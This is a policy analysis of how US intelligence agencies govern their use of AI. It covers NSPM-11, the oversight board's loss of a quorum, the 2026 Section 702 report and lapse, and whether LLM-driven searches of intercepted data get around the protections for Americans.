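Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, give a more mixed assessment in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" because both presidents made commanders accountable for how they use AI, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, approves of combining faster adoption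 with testing, but points out that NSPM-11 leaves open who decides which surveillance is unlawful. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law.

Horowitz's point about continuity applies better to the military than to intelligence work on Americans. Biden's framework gave agencies that analyse Americans' data specific duties, such as checking for bias. NSPM-11 replaces these with a general duty to obey the law.

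### One traveller under four sets of rules

Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model on a classified system to rank people flying to the United States by how closely they resemble known terrorists. Each week, analysts review the top 200 and decide which of them to nominate for a watchlist. A nurse from Ohio visits her cousin in Istanbul, not knowing that he is an NSA target, and the model ranks her 40th when she flies home.

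Real programs come close to this. Customs officers use the Automated Targeting System, which applies secret rules to judge whether travellers are a threat, according to the *Comment of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center* (2024). It is not publicly known whether the system uses AI. The comment also cites a 2023 surveillance court opinion noting that the NSA might soon automate the analysis of Section 702 data to pick out travellers for extra scrutiny, without human inspection.

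| Rules | What the agency must do | Who can waive it | What the nurse learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles and framework | Nothing binding. Staff should consider the questions on purpose, bias, testing and human review. | Nobody needs to, because the questions are voluntary. | Nothing |
| 2024 framework | Assess the risks, test the model, check for bias and get an independent evaluation where practicable. | The agency's chief AI officer, for up to a year at a time | Nothing |
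| ICD 505, before June 2026 | Follow the 2024 practices and ODNI's ethics guidance, register the model and audit it. | The agency can waive the 2024 practices, but must tell ODNI. | Nothing, although analysts should normally know that AI produced the ranking. |
| NSPM-11, without the new policy | Obey existing law and test the model's reliability and security. | NSPM-11 has no waiver for these duties. | Nothing |

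The 2024 framework would have protected her best, if the agency accepted that her case was covered. The agency could have argued that the model only sorts a queue and that analysts do the classifying. This argument is weak, because the model's sorting determines whom the analysts look at, but the agency itself would have decided whether the framework applied.

None of the rules would require the agency to tell her about the model. If she had worked for the agency and lost her access to classified information, the 2024 framework would generally have required it to tell her that AI had informed the decision. It would also have given her a way to dispute the decision, where practicable.

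The watchlist system does not fill this gap. Americans on the No Fly List can get confirmation that they are on it, but the ACLU and Brennan Center point out that the government can withhold its reasons. For other watchlists, the government does not even confirm whether someone is listed. The nurse could not explain that she was visiting family, because she would not know she needed to. Some of this secrecy is justified, since explaining the model to a real terrorist would help him avoid detection.

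### Whether the tools work, and who checks

The ACLU and the Brennan Center argued in their July 2024 comment for a PCLOB public forum that agencies were expanding their use of AI without showing that the programs it supported were effective. In 2020, OMB's regulatory review office rejected a Homeland Security plan to collect more social media details from travellers and immigrants because the department had not shown that the information would be useful. The following year, ODNI found that checking social media had "very little impact" on the accuracy of screening visa applicants.

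These findings concern older methods. Today's LLMs are much better at understanding slang, sarcasm and foreign languages, but they still cannot find evidence of terrorism in posts that contain none. An agency would have to test whether the new tools improve screening or just flag more people.

Agencies need to test for bias for the same reason. The ACLU and Brennan Center cite 2021 Stanford research that found an early OpenAI model disproportionately associated Muslims with violence and terrorism. Current models may behave differently, but a model that ranks travellers could still learn a similar pattern from past watchlist decisions. Biden's framework required agencies to look for such disparities in high-impact systems, but NSPM-11 does not mention them.

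The two organisations wanted agencies to stop using AI that they had not tested properly or whose risks they could not reduce. Less than four months later, Biden's framework adopted much of what they had asked for. But agencies could waive the requirements, and their own staff checked compliance, although the critics had asked for outside scrutiny.

### The ACLU's lawsuit over NSA records

Outsiders need records to check how agencies follow their AI rules. On March 7, 2024, the ACLU asked the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's inspector general for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the NSA's plans for AI, a study of how generative AI would affect the agency, and any assessments of the risks to privacy and civil rights. It also asked for a 2022 report by the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department that evaluated the NSA's use of AI in intercepting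 communications.

None of the three produced any records within the legal time limit, and the ACLU sued on April 25. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that withholding the documents broke ODNI's promise of transparency. Although ODNI could reply that it promised transparency only within the limits of security, according to the complaint neither the NSA nor ODNI had explained why it was withholding the records, and the public had not seen even redacted versions of the plans and studies.

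Only a small part of the inspectors' findings is public. The NSA inspector general told Congress that the agency had "areas of improvement" in its requirements for documenting AI tools. This is a serious weakness because an agency without good records of its AI systems cannot reliably audit them or identify which are high impact. The central registry in ICD 505 should help if agencies keep it up to date, but only the intelligence community has access to it.

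The ACLU (2024) lists the lawsuit as ongoing on a page that it last updated in May 2024.

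## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and the review of AI-assisted surveillance

The ACLU had to sue for records of how the NSA checks its AI. Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board access to classified material, so the board can read such records without suing. This makes it the obvious body to examine how agencies use AI on intercepted messages. But four of its five seats have been empty since early 2025, and it does not appear to have published a review of the subject.

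### What the Board can do

Congress set up the Board in its present form in 2007 to weigh counterterrorism programs against privacy and civil liberties. Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey describe its powers in Just Security. The Board can interview federal agencies' staff and see any documents it needs for its work, including classified ones. If an agency resists, the Board can complain to the agency's head. To get records from a private company, such as an AI vendor, it must go through the attorney general for a subpoena, and the attorney general also helps write the rules for Section 702 surveillance.

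The Board can only recommend changes, which agencies are free to ignore. Its influence comes from publishing facts that Congress would otherwise lack. Patel and Toomey credit its work on the NSA's bulk phone records program and on Section 702 with informing the debates about reform, but they call its report on Executive Order 12333 weak. One member criticised the Board for failing to seek the declassification of a report on XKeyscore, an NSA search system.

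The Board's remit covers counterterrorism, except for covert operations. Patel and Toomey point out that this limit could exclude AI used in counterintelligence investigations of Chinese Americans, or against racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments. If a terrorism analyst and a counterintelligence analyst used the same LLM, the Board would have a clear right to review only the terrorism analyst's work.

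The Board was also small even with all its members. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general had a budget of $214.9 million. Every Board member except the chair works part-time.

### The proposal for an AI overseer

The Board held a public forum on AI in July 2024. Patel and Toomey wanted Congress to go much further by expanding the Board or creating a new body modeled on it. They did not trust the agencies' internal offices to oversee AI on their own.

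The proposed overseer would cover all AI in national security systems, whatever its purpose, and would look for discrimination as well as privacy violations. It would follow each system from the first decision to use it through later changes, and could recommend that an agency stop using it. Its members would work full-time, with advice from outside technical experts. Congress would explicitly give the members access to training data, test procedures and the models themselves.

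Each agency would also have to name a senior official to tell the overseer about every AI system the agency used or planned to use. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, because the right to demand documents is of little use if the overseer doesn't know a system exists. ODNI's central registry of AI models could provide much of this information if the overseer were allowed to read it.

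But the new body could still only make recommendations, and Patel and Toomey did not propose any way to protect its members from being fired by the president. Within a year, the lack of such protection had become the Board's main problem.

### One member and no quorum

President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members in early 2025. Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, became the only member. The Board needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*.

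Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a federal district court ruled in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* that firing them had violated the Board's governing statute. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that the statute does not clearly protect members from removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025).

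On July 1, 2025, the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and the suspension kept the two men off the Board. The court later put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with the fired members. The announcements on PCLOB's *Events and Press* mention no current member except Williams, so the Board probably still had no quorum in early December.

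The Board's staff have kept working under a policy the Board adopted in October 2024, before the removals, which lets them publish reports without a vote. Williams said in February 2025 that they would continue with a project the Board had already approved. A new investigation seems to need a quorum, so the staff may be unable to start a review of LLM searches unless the Board approved one before it lost its members.

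The remaining staff do sometimes criticise the agencies. In a recent report on how the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats, they concluded that the process lacks rigor and has little effect on where the bureau puts its resources. But that criticism is about effectiveness, and civil liberties critics are mainly concerned about intrusion.

### The 2026 report on Section 702

The Board approved a new review of Section 702 in December 2024, and its staff published the results on April 2, 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to expire. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) concludes that the program is one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms have so far helped privacy. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information from the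 NSA.

The main figures on compliance cover different periods:

- **Choice of targets, 2021 to 2024:** The NSA followed its targeting rules at least 99.82 percent of the time and the FBI at least 99.96 percent.
- **FBI searches for Americans, 2023 to 2025:** The yearly number of US person queries fell by about 87 percent, from 57,094 to 7,413.
- **Compliance of those searches, April to November 2024:** 98.5 percent followed the rules.
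- **Sensitive FBI searches, 2024 to 2025:** Searches on terms connected with political, media or religious groups, or with prominent people in them, rose from 227 to 839.

The targeting figures come from assessments by ODNI and the Justice Department. They measure whether an agency chose a permitted foreign target for a valid reason, not how many Americans' messages it collected in the process. If a nurse in Ohio wrote every day to a cousin who was a permitted target, the NSA could collect all of her messages to him and still have a perfect compliance record.

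Most of the 87 percent fall happened by 2024, when the FBI ran 5,518 queries. The number then rose by about a third in 2025. The growth in sensitive searches deserves more attention than it has received, because they are the most likely to involve political activity. The increase does not prove abuse, since the FBI might be searching for members of a religious group that foreign hackers had attacked.

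The staff's main worry about the fall was that it might have gone too far. Government officials told them that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might be discouraging agents from running useful searches. The staff also suggested that agencies might not be using Section 702 data enough to vet foreign travellers.

Critics dismissed the report as the work of one member. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU told Nextgov that it "should not be taken seriously", and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report". A Board spokesperson replied that the staff were producing professional reports under rules that a full quorum had adopted. Supporters of Section 702 welcomed the findings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes them as a strong case for renewal.

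Hamadanchy's objection is too broad if it includes the numbers. ODNI publishes the query counts itself, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches on a wide scale. The critics have a stronger case about the staff's judgments. Members of different parties might well have disagreed about whether 7,413 searches is too few or too many, and a full Board would have had to vote on the answer.

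The report's table of contents lists no section on AI. According to a footnote, the staff also examined some "more minor" changes to agencies' procedures and found that they raised no new privacy issues. The footnote does not identify the changes, so readers cannot tell from it whether they included an automated CIA system for processing Section 702 data, which the surveillance court approved in 2024, during the period under review.

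### A search that names nobody

Patel worries in Just Security that an LLM can find an American even when nobody has typed that person's name. Only some of the query rules cover such a search.

Under Section 702, a query is the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw collected data. Every query, whether or not it concerns an American, must generally pass three tests. The person running it must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary material. A question typed to an LLM probably counts as a query under this definition, because its words are used to retrieve the data.

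The extra protections for Americans, including the FBI's approval and audit requirements, apply only when a search uses a "US person term", meaning one that identifies an American. Agencies must keep a record of each such term.

Suppose the FBI is investigating the shipping firm in Istanbul that employs the nurse's cousin. Its agents can therefore search his messages, including the email in which she mentioned her debts. (The FBI had access to raw data from only about 3 percent of Section 702 targets in 2025, those connected with its own national security investigations.) An agent could find her in three ways:

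| Question | The agent types her email address | The agent asks an LLM which Americans in contact with the firm's staff need money | The LLM then searches for her name by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the three general tests apply? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Is there a US person term? | Yes | No | Yes, but the model chose it |
| Does anyone have to approve it first? | Yes, a supervisor or attorney | Apparently not | They should, if the software stops to ask |
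| Does it enter the yearly count of US person queries? | Yes | Apparently not | Only if the software records it |

The open question could easily pass the first two tests, since the firm might be recruiting Americans with money problems as couriers. A supervisor might object under the third test that the question would expose too many innocent people's finances, but the agent could ask it without a supervisor's approval.

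Patel's example, a question about who is organising a protest, would be harder to justify because it has no obvious connection to foreign intelligence. The existing rules offer more protection against that search than Patel suggests, but less against a reasonable question that happens to return the same people.

### What the surveillance court has decided

Some of the court's reasoning about automation is public. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 student note in the Texas Law Review, examines two decisions. In 2023 the court let the NSA exclude "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing includes any action a machine starts to identify, label or organise collected data, as long as the action does not show the data to a person or use it for an investigation. In 2024 the court approved the CIA system, which processes messages as they arrive but returns them only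 when an analyst runs a query.

Redactions hide how these systems work, but the note suggests that the systems probably resemble a modern search engine. An ordinary index lists the documents that contain each word. An LLM can instead convert each document into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same to the analyst's question, and retrieve the documents whose numbers are closest. The nurse's email could then match a question about debt even if she had written only that she was behind on the rent.

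The court reasoned that organising data does little harm to privacy until the result is seen or used. Software could use the data without any human involvement, the court said, for example by putting an American on a no-fly list. The note concludes that AI may prepare the data but that a human analyst must start each query, because the analyst has to justify the search before seeing what is in the database. It argues that current AI systems probably cannot give that justification without looking at the data first.

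This is a substantial safeguard, and it addresses part of Patel's concern about models that write and refine their own searches. It does less about the open question in the table, because a human starts that search. The definition of processing could make such questions easier to ask. A model might label every incoming message by subject, including "money trouble" or "attended a protest", without running a query. An analyst who later searched for one of those labels would be running a query, but the query would not include an American's name.

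Courts disagree about how much these searches intrude on Americans. The surveillance court holds that searching for Americans in Section 702 data is reasonable without a warrant, because the targeting and deletion rules limit what the database contains. The note takes the same position and adds that messages to a foreign target reveal much less about a person than a search of their phone would. In 2019, however, a federal appeals court in New York held that each search for an American must be reasonable in its own right, and suggested that some might require a warrant.

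The note's comparison with a phone is somewhat persuasive even for LLMs. Section 702 gives the government only the nurse's messages with her cousin, so a model could not read her messages to friends in Ohio under that authority. But it could summarise years of family correspondence in seconds, and an agency might let it combine the summary with purchased location data.

Data collected under Executive Order 12333 has fewer protections. The FBI can search it for information about Americans if it has a "valid purpose" and otherwise obeys the law, so it makes little difference whether the agent types a name or asks an open question. The CIA has run bulk programs under the order that collected Americans' financial records. Agencies do not regularly publish counts of searches under the order.

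Patel wants Congress to make agencies disclose how their models perform and affect Americans, and prove that the rules on searching, masking and deletion still work when analysts use the models. A regulator could also require approval based on what a search returns. For example, if a model's answer would identify an American, the software could hide the name until a supervisor agreed to reveal it. That would slow some urgent investigations, although agencies could make an exception for emergencies.

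### The lapse of Section 702

Congress had a chance to address this in 2026, when Section 702 came up for renewal. In April, after the Senate rejected a three-year renewal, Congress extended the law for 45 days. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to lead ODNI temporarily. According to *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the choice derailed a vote on the law. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, a week before Pulte was due to start.

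Pulte's tenure was short. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director on July 28 by 51 votes to 47. That day Pulte announced a fifth round of dismissals, which he said had reduced the staff by about 30 percent within weeks, according to Roll Call's *Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how the cuts affected ODNI's civil liberties office, which had helped the Board's staff with their April report. Any losses there would matter more than usual because the Board is unable to take over the office's work.

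The Brennan Center calculates that the court's March approval lets collection continue until March 17, 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could leave Americans with fewer protections than the lapsed law.

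In November, Clayton joined the attorney general and the CIA director in asking Congress to restore Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to restore it before the new Congress takes office. One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). In Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the ACLU, the Brennan Center and other groups oppose this because they expect to have more influence once Democrats control Congress. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed the law as lapsed.

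The groups' main demand is a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. The Congressional Research Service describes one version, which would require a warrant to search Section 702 data "using U.S. person terms." Under that wording, an agent would need a warrant to search for the nurse's email address, but apparently not to ask an LLM the question that leads to her.
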